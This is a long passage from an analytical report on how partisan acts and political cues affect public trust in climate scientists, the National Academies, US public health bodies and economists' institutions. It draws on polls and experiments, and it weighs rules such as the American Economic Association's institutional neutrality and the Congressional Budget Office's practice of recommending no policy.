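Some climate scientists did take sides. Shortly before the 2004 election Hansen told an audience in Iowa that he would vote for John Kerry, and in 2009 police arrested him at a protest against mountaintop coal mining. Judging by the experiments on endorsements and political posts, such acts probably lower trust among Republicans who hear of them.

The timing fits less well. Republican scepticism began growing in the 1990s, long before the March for Science or academics' posts on Twitter, and few voters have probably heard of a lecture in Iowa. To test the explanation properly, researchers would need to count climate scientists' partisan acts each year, and how many Republicans learned of each, and compare those counts with the polls.

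Surveys about scientists' proper role do not settle whether activism lowers trust either. APS News' *Public opinion divided over role of scientists in policymaking* (2024) describes a public split over whether scientists should help make policy, and stark differences in trust between the parties. Resentment of activism may lead some Republicans to distrust scientists, but those who already distrust scientists will also want them kept away from policy, so a single survey cannot show which came first.

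### Cues from Democratic politicians

Most voters can't judge climate models for themselves, so they look for shortcuts such as party cues, which signal where their party stands. *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2021) explains that people may follow these cues mechanically, with little regard for their accuracy. A cue can also repel voters, as when a Republican hears Al Gore call for climate action and concludes that it is a Democratic cause.

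Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, tested whether this could explain the trend. They combined nearly 200 opinion polls into yearly measures of climate scepticism for 1986 to 2014 and quarterly measures for 2001 to 2014. They then used automated analysis to measure how often possible causes, including statements by each party's politicians, appeared in news coverage over the same periods.

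Cues from Democratic leaders were the most consistent predictor of scepticism, among the public as a whole and among Republicans in particular. These cues "lead, rather than follow, public opinion on this topic" (ZME Science, 2020), and changes in opinion did not predict later changes in the cues (Big Think). Merkley and Stecula also ran an experiment in which about 3,000 adults read a statement about the scientific consensus together with a cue from a Republican or a Democrat. Some participants became more sceptical in response to the cues. Earlier researchers had found a similar effect among Democrats before the Iraq War, so Republicans are not unusual in this respect.

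*Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)* (Tesler, 2017) compares global warming with evolution, two subjects on which scientists agree but many conservatives doubt them. Conservatives who followed the news closely were more likely to doubt global warming, but following the news made no difference to their views on evolution. If conservatives simply disliked scientists, the pattern should have been the same for both subjects. Doubt about climate change seems to come largely from what people hear in political news.

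This is the best long-run evidence for any of the four explanations, but the yearly series has only 29 points and the quarterly one 56, which is not many for separating several causes that moved together. Although the cues came before the changes in opinion, an earlier event could have caused both. *Time to Wake Up* (2021), an analysis of speeches in Congress from 1996 to 2015, found that legislators' attention to climate change responds to news stories and outside events. Democrats spoke most about climate when a treaty or a bill was pending, which is also when industry had most reason to campaign and voters had most reason to think about costs. The polls measured scepticism about climate change, not trust in climate scientists, so they are only indirect evidence of that trust.

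### Industry money and dislike of regulation

Industry did organise against climate science. In 1998 a group working with the American Petroleum Institute drew up a plan that defined victory as average citizens recognising "uncertainties in climate science". *Inside the campaign to discredit a key climate science report* (Hiar, Clark and Harvey, 2026) describes more recent attacks by allies of the fossil fuel industry on attribution science, a newer field that estimates how much climate change worsened a particular disaster. Plaintiffs can use these estimates in lawsuits against oil companies.

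It is harder to show how much the campaigns changed voters' minds. In an essay, the Breakthrough Institute, an environmental think tank that often disagrees with the environmental movement, argued that even mainstream conservative outlets had a mixed record on climate, and that Republicans mostly heard warnings from politicians they opposed. If so, outright denial in the news cannot explain much. But this argument covers only what news audiences saw. Companies can also fund candidates and lobby legislators, and a Republican politician persuaded in private then gives voters a party cue in public. Merkley and Stecula's method would count that politician's statement but not the funding or lobbying behind it.

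The explanation that people dislike regulation has direct experimental support. In a 2014 paper, the psychologists Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay had people read the same forecast of rising temperatures with different remedies attached. When the remedy was government regulation, 22% of Republicans agreed that temperatures would rise as much as the forecast. When it was a free-market remedy, such as new technology, 55% did. The Muhlenberg and Pew results roughly fit this pattern. About half of Republicans accept that the Earth is warming, but only a fifth accept that humans are the main cause, the claim that implies limits on emissions.

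The EPA began by disputing the science, but E&E News' *House Republicans target National Academies climate report — again* reports that the agency backed away from that attack in its final repeal. Officials who wanted the regulation gone could remove it without winning the scientific argument. But Kotcher's fictional meteorologist lost no credibility by asking for limits on coal plants, so calling for regulation does not always reduce trust in the messenger.

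All four pressures were present in 2009, when scientists protested, Democrats promoted a bill, industry lobbied against it and the bill threatened higher energy prices, so polls from that year cannot show how much each one lowered trust. A coalition can separate at least two of the causes by experiment. It can split a sample randomly into four groups and give them all the same scientific finding, varying whether it is attributed to a Democrat or a Republican and whether the proposed remedy is regulation or new technology. If the politician's party makes the larger difference, the coalition needs better messengers. If the remedy does, it should look for policies that the sceptical party can accept. A rule against endorsements would solve neither problem, but it would remove one source of damage that members control.

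### Relevant to policy without prescribing it

Climate scientists' best-known safeguard is a rule of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two United Nations agencies set up in 1988 to assess research for governments. The panel's reports must be relevant to policy without prescribing it. Authors may describe what would happen under different policies and what each would cost, but may not recommend one.

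The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) writes conditional statements. In 2018, for example, it reported that keeping warming to 1.5 °C, with little or no overshoot, would require net carbon dioxide emissions to fall by about 45% from 2010 levels by 2030. Governments had asked for the analysis, and the panel did not tell them to adopt the target. They also approve each report's summary line by line, so any government that disputes a sentence can object before publication.

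This gave the panel's findings unusual official acceptance. Saudi Arabia and American administrations of both parties took part in approving its summaries. But the rule could not control how other people used the findings. Activists and politicians soon turned the 2030 figure into a warning that the world had twelve years left, and a Republican who heard that from a Democrat received a party cue, however carefully the panel had worded its report. The rule also did not ensure that governments would stay in the panel. In January 2026 the Trump administration announced that the United States would leave.

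The rule also did little to help in November 2009, shortly before a climate summit in Copenhagen, when hackers released more than 1,000 emails stolen from the University of East Anglia in England. In one of them, Phil Jones, who directed the university's Climatic Research Unit, wrote that he and a colleague would keep two papers out of the panel's next report. Critics accused the scientists of suppressing evidence and withholding data, charges that a ban on recommending policies does not rebut.

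The panel's procedures did more to protect it. Jones was one of many authors, outside reviewers had commented on the drafts, and the published report cited both papers. An inquiry led by Muir Russell, a former senior civil servant, found no reason to doubt the scientists' honesty but criticised them for not being open enough. The panel did not adopt a conflict-of-interest policy until 2011.

The authors' reputation suffered even though the assessment's conclusions survived. Anthony Leiserowitz of Yale University and colleagues compared national surveys from 2008 and 2010 and concluded that the emails had reduced trust in scientists, mainly among conservatives and people with strongly individualistic views. The comparison cannot rule out other causes, such as the failed climate bill and the deep recession, which fell between the two surveys.

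### The dispute over the National Academies' climate study

The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, a private body that grew out of an academy Congress chartered in 1863, have a similar rule against undertaking work that people would view as advocacy for a specific policy. In August 2025, about a week after the EPA proposed to rescind its 2009 endangerment finding, the National Academies (2025) announced a fast, self-funded review of the evidence, timed to inform the agency's decision. On 17 September the review panel concluded that the finding was accurate and that the evidence for it had become stronger.

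That conclusion is scientific, but it also answered the legal question that the EPA had just reopened. The Republican-controlled House Science Committee (2026) asked the Academies whether they had considered that the study might break their own rule. An organisation that recommends no policy can still appear to take a side through its choice of subject and timing.

Other Republicans made the charge more bluntly. James Comer, chairman of the House Oversight Committee, called the study "a blatant partisan act" in the committee's press release *Comer Investigates the National Academy of Sciences for Undermining the EPA* (2025). Marcia McNutt, then president of the National Academy of Sciences, replied in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *James Comer Probing Major Science Group* (2025) that the Academies often start studies without being asked and that the EPA had invited everyone to comment.

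The three congressional documents about the panel do not mention political donations by its members, although these would have been an easy target. Comer's release criticised the members' "positions and affiliations". His follow-up letter (Comer, 2026) relied on public statements, financial ties and internal emails, and the House Science Committee's letter concerned the timetable, funding and the policy on bias. The closest reference is in a footnote to a letter about another panel, on attribution science, which the Office of Rep. Franklin (2026) published. The footnote repeats a description of the leaders of the Heising-Simons Foundation, one of that panel's sponsors, as "major Democratic Party donors".

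According to *Feds try to dodge lawsuit against their bogus climate report* (Timmer, 2025), Comer faulted a panel member in his first letter, in September 2025, for endorsing Joe Biden because of his climate policies. Comer also objected that the panel's chair, the molecular biologist Shirley Tilghman, advised a philanthropic alliance with indirect links to a progressive consulting firm. In both complaints, he used a member's outside associations as evidence against the whole panel.

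Some of the charges are weak. Comer wrote in 2026 that the Academies had prejudged the result, because the press release "announcing the review" already called the evidence of harm "beyond scientific dispute", but his own footnote dates that release to 17 September 2025, the day the finished report came out. The panel was less uniform than its critics implied. E&E News' *National Academies clap back at Trump team on climate* notes that several of its 16 members had worked in the fossil fuel industry, and that the reviewers included Tim Gallaudet, who led the federal weather and ocean agency during Trump's first term. Inside Climate News' *Fossil-Fuel Funded GOP Leaders Claim a Renowned Scientific Institution Has ‘Potential Conflicts’* reported that the Republican leaders who questioned the panel's independence had received generous donations from fossil fuel interests.

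Other charges had more substance, and most came from the Academies' internal records. Before the panel existed, McNutt told a donor that the EPA was relying on "a very biased report from a handful of climate deniers". A funding memo promised that the panel would exclude people who had publicly taken strong positions that "could be viewed as politically-driven", yet Comer found that many members had made public statements in line with the panel's eventual conclusions. Staff kept one scientist, Inez Fung, off the panel because of possible bias and then chose her as a reviewer. None of this makes the panel's conclusion wrong, but opponents could use each departure from the standard the Academies had set themselves.

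The most damaging material came from a different project, a guide for judges that the Academies and the research agency of the federal courts published in December 2025. Pielke (2026), in *“Behind the Scenes” at the National Academies*, reports that more than 40% of the text on attributing extreme weather to climate change in the guide's climate science chapter was copied or lightly reworded from an article led by Michael Burger, a lawyer affiliated with a firm that represents cities and counties suing oil companies. The chapter did not name him as an author. The courts' agency withdrew the chapter, and the House Science Committee then cited the episode as a reason to doubt the separate panel on greenhouse gases.

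President Trump threatened the National Academies' funding in the summer of 2026. The Academies had little room to resist, since about 85% of their money comes from government sources. In August, they agreed to review how the disputed chapter had come about, while their three presidents reaffirmed their support for climate science (Clark, 2026, *National Academies backtracks on disputed climate science chapter, will review process*).

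Democrats will set the House Science Committee's agenda from January 2027. Representative Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, listed climate science and changes at the EPA among its priorities in an interview, *A New Top Priority for House Democrats?* (Curwood and Doering, 2026). Friendly hearings may help protect the Academies' budget. If Merkley and Stecula are right, the hearings may also make Republican voters more sceptical, unless some of the Academies' defenders are Republicans.

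## Decide which acts count as partisan: public health bodies

James Comer called the National Academies' climate study a partisan act, though the Academies recommended no policy and endorsed no candidate. Opponents will use the broadest definition of a partisan act they can, so a coalition that asks its members to avoid such acts has to define them. Public health bodies are good test cases because they count infections, which rarely offends anyone, but also advise on school closures and vaccines, which affect almost every family.

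### Five kinds of act

The acts in this table run from ordinary scientific work to open electoral politics.

| Act | Public health example |
|---|---|
| Reporting evidence | A state health department publishes the week's measles cases |
| Recommending a measure | A society of paediatricians advises parents to vaccinate their children against measles |
| Weighing one value against another | A health officer judges that reopening schools is worth some extra infections |
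| Criticising an officeholder | In September 2025 more than 20 medical and public health societies called on the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., to resign |
| Supporting or opposing a candidate | In October 2020 the editors of the *New England Journal of Medicine* urged Americans not to let the country's leaders keep their jobs |

Written rules usually forbid only the acts in the last row. Under US tax law, charities may not support or oppose candidates, but they may publish research, criticise officials and, within limits, lobby for bills. The Hatch Act of 1939 forbids federal employees from campaigning at work or using their official authority to influence an election. Lawmakers chose a line that is easy to check, since anyone can look up who is running. Criticism of an officeholder is harder to classify, so the tax authorities consider circumstances such as how soon an election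 follows and whether the critic mentions voting.

These rules keep tax-exempt money and government power out of campaigns. Lawmakers did not write them to protect experts' credibility, and a legal act can still reduce trust in whoever did it.

Most disputes are about the rows in between. Epidemiologists can estimate how many infections a school closure will prevent, but whether that is worth a term of lost lessons depends on how much people value each, and epidemiologists have no special authority on that. Supporters of different parties tend to rank such values differently, so a judgement that experts consider common sense may sound partisan.

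In *The Price When Public Health Professionals Get Political Is Lost Credibility*, Sandman (2020), a risk communication consultant, calls policy advice a legitimate grey area. Sandman sees little harm in a scientist telling people which policies might help if they accept the science, but does see harm when experts present personal preferences as scientific judgements.

### The open letter of June 2020

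On 30 April 2020 armed protesters entered the Michigan State Capitol to oppose stay-at-home orders, and infectious disease physicians and health officials publicly condemned the protesters. A month later, after a police officer killed George Floyd in Minneapolis, much larger crowds marched against racism. A group of health professionals, many from the University of Washington, wrote an open letter supporting the marches. KVIA's *Over 1,000 health professionals sign a letter saying, Don’t shut down protests* prints it in full. The 1,288 people who signed as individuals included "community stakeholders" as well as health professionals.

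Much of the letter was ordinary health advice. The signatories recommended masks and distance between marchers, asked police not to use tear gas or hold people in confined spaces, and told authorities to expect more infections. But they also wrote that they did "not condemn these gatherings as risky for COVID-19 transmission", and that this was not "a permissive stance on all gatherings". They singled out protests against stay-at-home orders, which they described as rooted in white nationalism.

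Critics accused the profession of a double standard. Sandman argued that experts had let their approval of the marches change what they told people about the risk. Many now stressed that the virus spreads little outdoors, which they had rarely mentioned about events they disapproved of. They also treated racism, but not the poverty caused by lockdowns, as a health issue. *Social Distancing Double Standards on Protests Betray Sound Health Policy*, in the conservative Daily Signal, warned against tying medical expertise to ideological movements. The left-leaning Intercept also attacked the change of position, in *The abrupt radical reversal in how public health experts now speak* (2020).

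Defenders answered that the two kinds of protest were not alike. In an op-ed, three experts at the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health rejected "these false equivalencies" and argued that most marchers understood the risk but felt compelled to speak out against racism. The epidemiologists Julia Marcus and Gregg Gonsalves wrote in The Atlantic that experts had always tried to "maximize the health of the population across all aspects of life" (quoted in NextDraft's *Allow Me to Demonstrate*). The signatories pointed out that Black Americans were more likely to catch COVID-19 and to be hospitalized with it.

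These are good reasons to treat racism as a health problem. They do not show that the marches would prevent more deaths than they caused, and the signatories estimated neither number. Their conclusion was a value judgement on a question that sharply divided the parties. That month, 82% of Democratic voters and 25% of Republican voters said racism was a big problem in the United States, according to KFF (2020), a nonprofit health research organisation. Sandman was open to the argument that supporting the marches was worth the loss of credibility, but expected the loss whether or not it was worth it.

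Republicans' trust in health experts fell sharply that summer, but the letter can explain only a small part of the drop. KFF asked people in April, and again around the start of September, whom they trusted for reliable information about the coronavirus. Among Republicans, trust in the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main federal public health agency, fell from 90% to 60%. Trust in Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease specialist, fell from 77% to 48%, even though he had warned that the marches could spread the virus.

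If trust follows a bell curve, a fall from 90% to 60% is about one standard deviation, roughly eight times the drop in trust in scientists that *Nature*'s endorsement caused in Zhang's experiment. The CDC did not write the letter, and many Republicans never heard of it, so it is unlikely to have reduced trust in the agency by more than the endorsement reduced trust in scientists. The parties were also already moving apart. Pew Research Center (2020) found in April, weeks before the letter, that confidence in medical scientists had risen since the outbreak began, but only among Democrats.

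### The CDC during the pandemic

The CDC speaks for the government, and its director answers to a political appointee. During the pandemic its scientists mostly reported evidence and recommended measures, but supporters of both parties came to suspect it of acting for political reasons.

Politicians caused some of the suspicion. In April 2020, when the CDC began to recommend face coverings for everyone, President Trump announced the advice and said he would not follow it. That September, journalists reported that political appointees had pressed the CDC to change its weekly scientific reports. The agency also told states to be ready to distribute a vaccine by 1 November, two days before the presidential election. KFF's September poll found that 62% of adults, including 85% of Democrats, worried that the administration would pressure regulators to rush a vaccine, and that 42% thought the CDC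 paid too much attention to politics.

The agency's own choices also damaged its reputation. In 2021, under President Biden, emails showed that the CDC had added wording suggested by a teachers' union to its guidance on reopening schools. Consulting people who work in schools is reasonable, but the union was a major supporter of Biden's party, and Republicans cited the emails as proof that the agency took political orders.

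Attacks by politicians do not always damage trust. *Democratic criticism of COVID-19 models — but not Republican criticism — erodes public trust* (Dolan, 2020) describes an experiment in which Republicans' criticism of epidemiological models had little effect on trust in science, while Democrats' criticism reduced it. Perhaps people expected Republicans to criticise the models and so learned little when they did. This resembles Zhang's finding that unexpected endorsements do the most damage. But a single message in an experiment is a poor guide to the effect of months of daily criticism, so Republican politicians may still be partly to blame for the 30-point fall.

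### Medical societies on social questions

A medical society speaks in its members' name, so members who disagree cannot decline to sign, as they could with the open letter. In 2018 the American College of Physicians, which represents specialists in internal medicine, recommended stricter gun laws. The National Rifle Association told doctors to stay in their lane, and thousands replied that treating gunshot wounds was part of their job. In 2020 the National Foundation for Infectious Diseases (NFID) issued a statement on racism and public health that drew on CDC information about COVID-19 in minority groups.

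Both sides had a point. Doctors know more than most people about what bullets and infections do to patients, but they have no special knowledge of how to weigh gun ownership against deaths. A medical society that recommends a gun law has already made that judgment.

Such statements have not visibly hurt individual doctors. In July 2026 KFF reported that health care providers were the most trusted source of health information among supporters of both parties. Under Tirole's model, this may be because patients know their own doctor's record and have little need to rely on the profession's. A medical society has no such record with people who are not its members, so their trust in doctors may not extend to it.

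### The split over vaccine advice

For decades the American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP), the main US society of children's doctors, published a vaccine schedule almost identical to the CDC's. That ended in 2025, after Kennedy, who had campaigned against vaccines for years, became health secretary. By January 2026 the administration had cut the number of diseases for which the CDC recommended routine vaccination from 17 to 11, according to KFF (2026). CIDRAP's *The State of US Vaccine Policy* recounts that the AAP then recommended vaccines against 18 diseases in its own schedule, and that twelve other medical organisations endorsed it.

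The AAP's schedule was the kind of recommendation it had always made, but the AAP and its allies also criticised officeholders. With more than 200 other health groups, the AAP asked Congress to investigate why the federal schedule had changed and why officials had ignored credible evidence, according to CIDRAP's *States, health organizations reject new CDC vaccine guidance*. It also planned to sue. Critics replied that the AAP was hardly neutral because it has partnerships with vaccine manufacturers, a point that appears in The Signal's *Majority of states reject CDC changes to child vaccine schedule* (2026). The partnerships are a fair reason to look closely at the AAP's evidence, but they do not explain why the advice diverged in 2025, because the federal position had moved furthest.

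State governments made the dispute look much more partisan. California, Oregon, Washington and Hawaii, all with Democratic governors, formed an alliance that recommends the AAP's schedule. Its announcement, the California Department of Public Health's *West Coast Health Alliance Recommends American Academy of Pediatrics Vaccine Schedule* (2026), objected that the CDC had not followed the established procedure. Healthcare Journal of Baton Rouge's *29 States and D.C. Now Reject Federal Vaccine Guidance* reports that by 10 March, 29 states and the District of Columbia had rejected federal guidance, including all 24 states with Democratic governors. About five of the 29 therefore had Republican governors. Some Republican-led states, such as Idaho and Missouri, said only that state law did not let them change their schedules without the legislature. Virginia joined the 29 after a Democrat replaced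 a Republican as governor, which makes the split between states easy to read as partisan.

Trump escalated the dispute on 10 August with an executive order calling for fewer recommended vaccines and for splitting the combined measles, mumps and rubella shot. *What Trump's Executive Order Could Mean for Childhood Vaccines* (Mosbergen, 2026) says the order also puts pressure on states to weaken their requirements. *The White House Takes Another Shot at Changing U.S. Childhood Vaccine Recommendations* (KFF, 2026) expected little immediate effect, because courts had blocked similar changes and states were already moving away from federal advice.

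Polls show a historic change in who trusts the CDC, though they disagree about where each party now stands.

| Poll and what it asked about | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| KFF, September 2020: information on the coronavirus | 74% | 70% | 60% |
| KFF, January 2026: information on vaccines | 55% | 46% | 43% |
| Harvard, March 2025: health recommendations | 92% | 77% | 63% |
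| Harvard, March 2026: health recommendations | 34% | 47% | 67% |

*One Year In* (2026), from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, reports that overall trust in the CDC stayed between 74% and 78% from 2022 to 2025, then fell to 50% in a single year, almost entirely because Democrats and independents lost trust. Republicans' trust is now 33 points higher than Democrats' in Harvard's poll but 12 points lower in KFF's. The polls' wording may explain part of the difference. Democrats who distrust the new recommendations may still think the agency's staff publish reliable information, while Republicans who like the recommendations may still doubt what the agency publishes about vaccines. A coalition that relied on only one of these polls could misjudge which party's trust it needs to win back.

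People may trust the CDC more when their own party runs it, but that is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Brian Castrucci, who heads the foundation that worked on the poll with Harvard, told PBS that Republican support might fall under another Democratic president. But in Harvard's March 2025 poll, 92% of Democrats still trusted the agency, although Trump had been president for two months and Kennedy health secretary for several weeks. Most of the fall in Democrats' trust therefore followed the new leaders' actions rather than their arrival. In Harvard's 2026 poll, 68% of adults agreed that leaders' personal beliefs had influenced recommendations too much.

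Kennedy had predicted that the shorter schedule would rebuild trust. KFF found in January that, of the people who had heard of the change, 53% trusted federal health agencies less because of it and 14% trusted them more. Among Republicans, about half said it made no difference. An earlier KFF poll showed that Republicans' trust in the CDC on vaccines rose about 10 points between 2023 and 2025, but by January 2026 it had fallen back to roughly its 2023 level. The administration had kept almost none of that gain, and it had lost a great deal of trust on the other side.

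Confidence in the older vaccines held up better than confidence in the agency. In January, at least 80% of each party's supporters thought the measles and polio vaccines were safe for children, and in October KFF (2026) again found high confidence in long-standing childhood vaccines in both parties. For COVID-19 vaccines, the figures were 79% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans. The AAP can therefore choose which advice to put first, and its measles advice can still appeal to supporters of both parties.

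### Finland, Germany and Britain

Public health advisers elsewhere also had to recommend unpopular measures during the pandemic, and some of them gained trust. Jallinoja, Vento and Väliverronen (2024), in *Trust in scientific institutions and experts during the first 2 years*, analysed five surveys of Finns between April 2020 and March 2022, with 5,448 responses in all. Respondents rated how well the Finnish Institute for Health and Welfare (THL) was handling the crisis. The odds of a favourable rating were about twice as high in the last survey as in the first.

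This happened although THL changed its advice on masks and suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine for a time. In late 2021, it also argued for looser restrictions than the ministry that oversees it wanted. Trust in the ministry fell early in the pandemic before recovering, and Jallinoja and colleagues suggest that disagreements with THL may have contributed.

Supporters of the Finns Party, a right-wing populist party, trusted THL less than any other party's supporters did. After adjustment for age, gender, education and date, the odds of rating THL well were 2.8 times as high among supporters of the centre-right National Coalition as among Finns Party supporters, and 4.8 times as high among Social Democrats. If half of Finns Party supporters rated THL well, for example, about 74% of National Coalition supporters and 83% of Social Democrats would.

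The National Coalition was in opposition too, so the gap was not simply between government and opposition voters. The Finns Party had not campaigned against THL and mostly avoided making the pandemic a party issue, and no major party opposed vaccination. Jallinoja and colleagues suspect that people who already distrusted health authorities had joined the Finns Party before 2020. If so, a body can behave carefully and still find one party's voters harder to reach, so a party gap does not prove that anyone committed a partisan act. But each survey sampled different people, so the results cannot show whether individuals changed their minds.

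The pattern was similar in Germany. *An anchor in troubled times* (Bromme, Mede and colleagues, 2022) found that average trust in science rose from 3.44 to 4.00 on a five-point scale between September 2019 and April 2020, then fell to 3.71 by November. Supporters of the AfD, a populist right-wing party, were more likely to lose trust after April.

The best evidence on what advisers can safely do comes from Britain. In *‘Follow the science’*, Seyd, Hamm and colleagues (2024) surveyed about 1,500 people in Britain and as many in the United States in February 2022. About half of them saw pairs of fictional scientific advisers and chose the one in each pair they would trust more for information on COVID-19. The advisers varied in eight ways, and the quality of their work mattered most. Participants chose advisers with high-quality work 62% of the time and those with low-quality work 34% of the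 time.

Independence from politicians came next. Participants chose 61% of advisers who kept to the evidence, but only 40% of those who adjusted their decisions to politicians' beliefs. Balancing the evidence against the needs of business made no difference. Weighing values does not by itself seem to reduce trust, at least when nobody links the value to a party. In the same survey, people's trust in scientists did not depend on whether they thought scientists shared their views on lockdowns.

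Americans who voted for right-wing parties trusted scientists less, but British voters for the Conservatives and the Brexit Party did not. One plausible reason is that a Conservative prime minister had ordered Britain's lockdowns and announced them beside the scientific advisers, so right-wing voters heard no clear signal from their own side to distrust the scientists. This protection against partisan distrust might not survive a change of government, and it depended on the closeness to politicians that, in the experiment, lowered trust.

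### Where to draw the line

A coalition can copy the legal rule for candidates and forbid members to support or oppose them. Calling for an officeholder's resignation deserves nearly the same caution, because it is a demand about who should hold power. Members can still criticise a decision, as the AAP's leaders did when they wrote that the federal schedule "no longer offers the optimal way to prevent illnesses in children". That claim was on their own subject, and another paediatrician could check it.

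Judgements about values need a different rule, since a ban would leave health bodies unable to say whether schools should open. Members can give their estimate of the risk first, present the judgement separately as their own, and then ask whether they would give the other party's supporters the same advice. Most of the 2020 letter could have passed this test, because masks, distance and an end to tear gas would have reduced infections just as well among people protesting against lockdowns. The letter failed because it recommended these measures for one set of protesters and condemned the other.

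The test has to be whether the member has been consistent, not whether a party objects. If a coalition counted every disputed statement as partisan, any officeholder could silence a member by contradicting it. Under that rule, the AAP would have had to withdraw vaccine advice in 2025 that it had given under presidents of both parties, because a new health secretary disagreed.

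## Write rules that bind the institution's own voice: economists

When a medical society recommends a gun law, members who disagree cannot opt out of the recommendation. Economists faced the same problem in the 1880s and responded with institutional neutrality, a rule that an organisation takes no position as a body while its members speak for themselves.

Economists need such a rule because many of them take sides. In 2016 Mitchell Langbert, Anthony Quain and Daniel Klein looked up the voter registrations of professors at 40 leading American universities and found 4.5 registered Democrats for every registered Republican in economics. Yet legislators of both parties rely on economists to tell them what their bills would cost.

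### The American Economic Association drops its platform

Richard Ely of Johns Hopkins University founded the American Economic Association, the profession's main society in the United States. He had studied in Germany, where economics professors advised the state on social reform, and wanted an American body with similar aims. His draft platform of 1885 called the state's "positive aid" indispensable to human progress. It also condemned laissez-faire, the doctrine that government should leave the economy alone, as "unsafe in politics and unsound in morals". According to Weisberger and Steinbaum's *Economists of the World, Unite!*, the founders cut that phrase so that the new body would not seem to have motives beyond science.

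They adopted most of the rest as a "statement of principles", which they called "a general indication of the views and the purposes" of the founders, according to *Economic essays*. The draft was already neutral on tariffs, the economic question that most divided Republicans from Democrats at the time. Ely had written, "We take no partisan attitude", according to HET Website's *American Economic Association*.

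Several economists who favoured free markets, including William Graham Sumner of Yale, saw the Association as socialist and refused to join. In December 1887 its council proposed removing the statement, and a year later the members adopted a new constitution without it. The American Economic Association's *General Contents and Index of Volumes I to XI* lists constitutional amendments at both meetings, and Ely's *Report of the proceedings of the American Economic Association* places the second meeting in Philadelphia on 26–29 December 1888.

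Ely himself had supplied an argument for the change. In his February 1887 essay *Political Economy in America*, he complained that colleges had hired economists as advocates, mostly of free trade or protection, and that this had reduced the profession's influence "to a minimum". Businessmen despised such professors, and workers took them for defenders of the existing order. Ely was attacking the older generation, but a free-market economist could have made the same complaint about the 1885 statement.

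The rule in its present form is among the purposes stated in the certificate of incorporation of 3 February 1923, which the American Economic Association (2020) publishes with its bylaws. The Association "as such" will take "no partisan attitude", and will not commit its members "to any position on practical economic questions". The first part would rule out endorsing a candidate, and the second also rules out most policy advocacy, such as recommending or opposing a tariff. The words "as such" leave each member free to endorse candidates and advocate policies.

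Neutrality attracted economists who had been put off by the Association's reforming aims. Those of the older school gradually joined after Ely resigned as secretary in 1892. Arthur Hadley, who had stayed away, was president in 1898 and 1899, and Ely succeeded him. But neutrality also drove out some of Ely's allies in the Midwest, who were disappointed by the change and founded a separate association in 1895 with the original reforming aims. According to the HET Website, Ely's election as president healed much of the rift.

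Other provisions make it hard for a small group to commit everyone else. A quorum at the annual meeting is 100 voting members, so 51 people could pass a resolution. If fewer than 1,000 members have voted on it, the executive committee can suspend the resolution and put it to the whole membership, with a statement of the opposing view on the ballot. Officers, who are the most likely to be mistaken for the Association's voice, are held to a stricter standard than ordinary members. The trustees can remove an officer, by a two-thirds vote, for conduct likely to harm the Association's reputation, but they can expel an ordinary member only for breaking the policies on professional conduct, harassment or conflicts of interest.

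Critics mainly complain that neutrality protected the Association at its members' expense. In the 1890s university authorities and their backers accused Ely, Edward Bemis and Edward Ross of teaching ideas hostile to business. In *A Brief History of the American Economic Association*, Bernstein (2008) finds that the three had to rely on powerful colleagues, not the Association, to defend them, and that Bemis's career never recovered. Bernstein writes that the Association "utterly failed" to defend members whom anti-communists attacked in the 1950s. In the 1960s it refused to take a position on the Vietnam War, which divided the members. Weisberger and Steinbaum argue that a neutral pose favours whoever benefits from present arrangements, since it silences the people who would challenge those arrangements.

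Part of this complaint is about how timidly the Association applied the rule. The Association can defend a professor's right to publish without endorsing what the professor wrote, and it has sometimes spoken out against governments that restricted research or speech. Weisberger and Steinbaum's objection is harder to answer. An organisation that says nothing about a policy leaves the argument to others, who may have more money. By giving up a collective voice for reform, the founders got a society that both camps would join. We don't know whether the public trusted economists more as a result, since there were no opinion polls in 1888 and few voters today could name the Association.

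### A budget office that recommends nothing

The Congressional Budget Office estimates what bills would cost, so it cannot stay silent on practical questions. Congress created it in the Congressional Budget Act of 1974, during a struggle with President Nixon over spending, to give legislators an alternative to the White House's figures. Ballotpedia's *Phillip Swagel*, an entry on the present director, quotes the office's purpose as providing "objective, impartial information about budgetary and economic issues".

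The Act requires the leaders of the House and Senate to choose a director "without regard to political affiliation". They appoint the director jointly for four years, and either chamber can remove the director by resolution. The president has no part in it. The Act does not forbid recommendations, but Alice Rivlin, the first director, ruled them out soon after the office opened in 1975, and every successor has kept that rule.

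The office's regular volumes of options for reducing the deficit show the effect most clearly. For one option, a tax on greenhouse gas emissions, the analysts estimate how much money it would raise, set out arguments for and against it, and leave the choice to Congress, much as the UN climate panel leaves the choice of emissions targets to governments. Each estimate goes through several layers of internal review, and outside experts read drafts of the longer reports. The office also publishes comparisons of its past forecasts with what happened.

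The office's staff need their own rules on politics because the Hatch Act covers the executive branch and the office is part of Congress. Its managers limit employees' political activity and check for financial conflicts of interest. These limits end when an employee leaves. The Federal Reserve faced this problem in 2019, when a former official publicly suggested that it consider the next election in its decisions.

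The appointments show that a director can have a political past. Roll Call's *Swagel officially chosen for CBO director, replacing Hall* (2019) notes that Phillip Swagel had served in George W. Bush's administration and was a scholar at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. The chairmen of the two budget committees, a Republican and a Democrat, announced the appointment together. ExecutiveGov's *Congress Extends Phillip Swagel's Term as Budget Office Director* reports that Patty Murray and Kevin McCarthy, also from opposite parties, reappointed Swagel four years later. Swagel was probably acceptable because both parties had a veto. They had one only because each controlled a chamber. When one party holds both chambers, the Act does not oblige it to consult the other.

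### Panels that publish every answer

During the Second World War the Association's leaders wanted to apply members' expertise to policy without breaking the neutrality rule. According to Bernstein, they settled on committees that would include "all academically respectable views" on a disputed question. But such a committee has to agree on a report, and the result is usually wording vague enough for everyone to sign.

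A panel at the University of Chicago's business school avoids this by never writing a joint report. Since 2011 its organisers have regularly sent a statement about economic policy to about 40 economists at leading American universities, chosen to include Democrats, Republicans and independents. Each member agrees, disagrees or answers "uncertain", rates their confidence from 1 to 10, and may add a comment. The school publishes every answer under the member's name.

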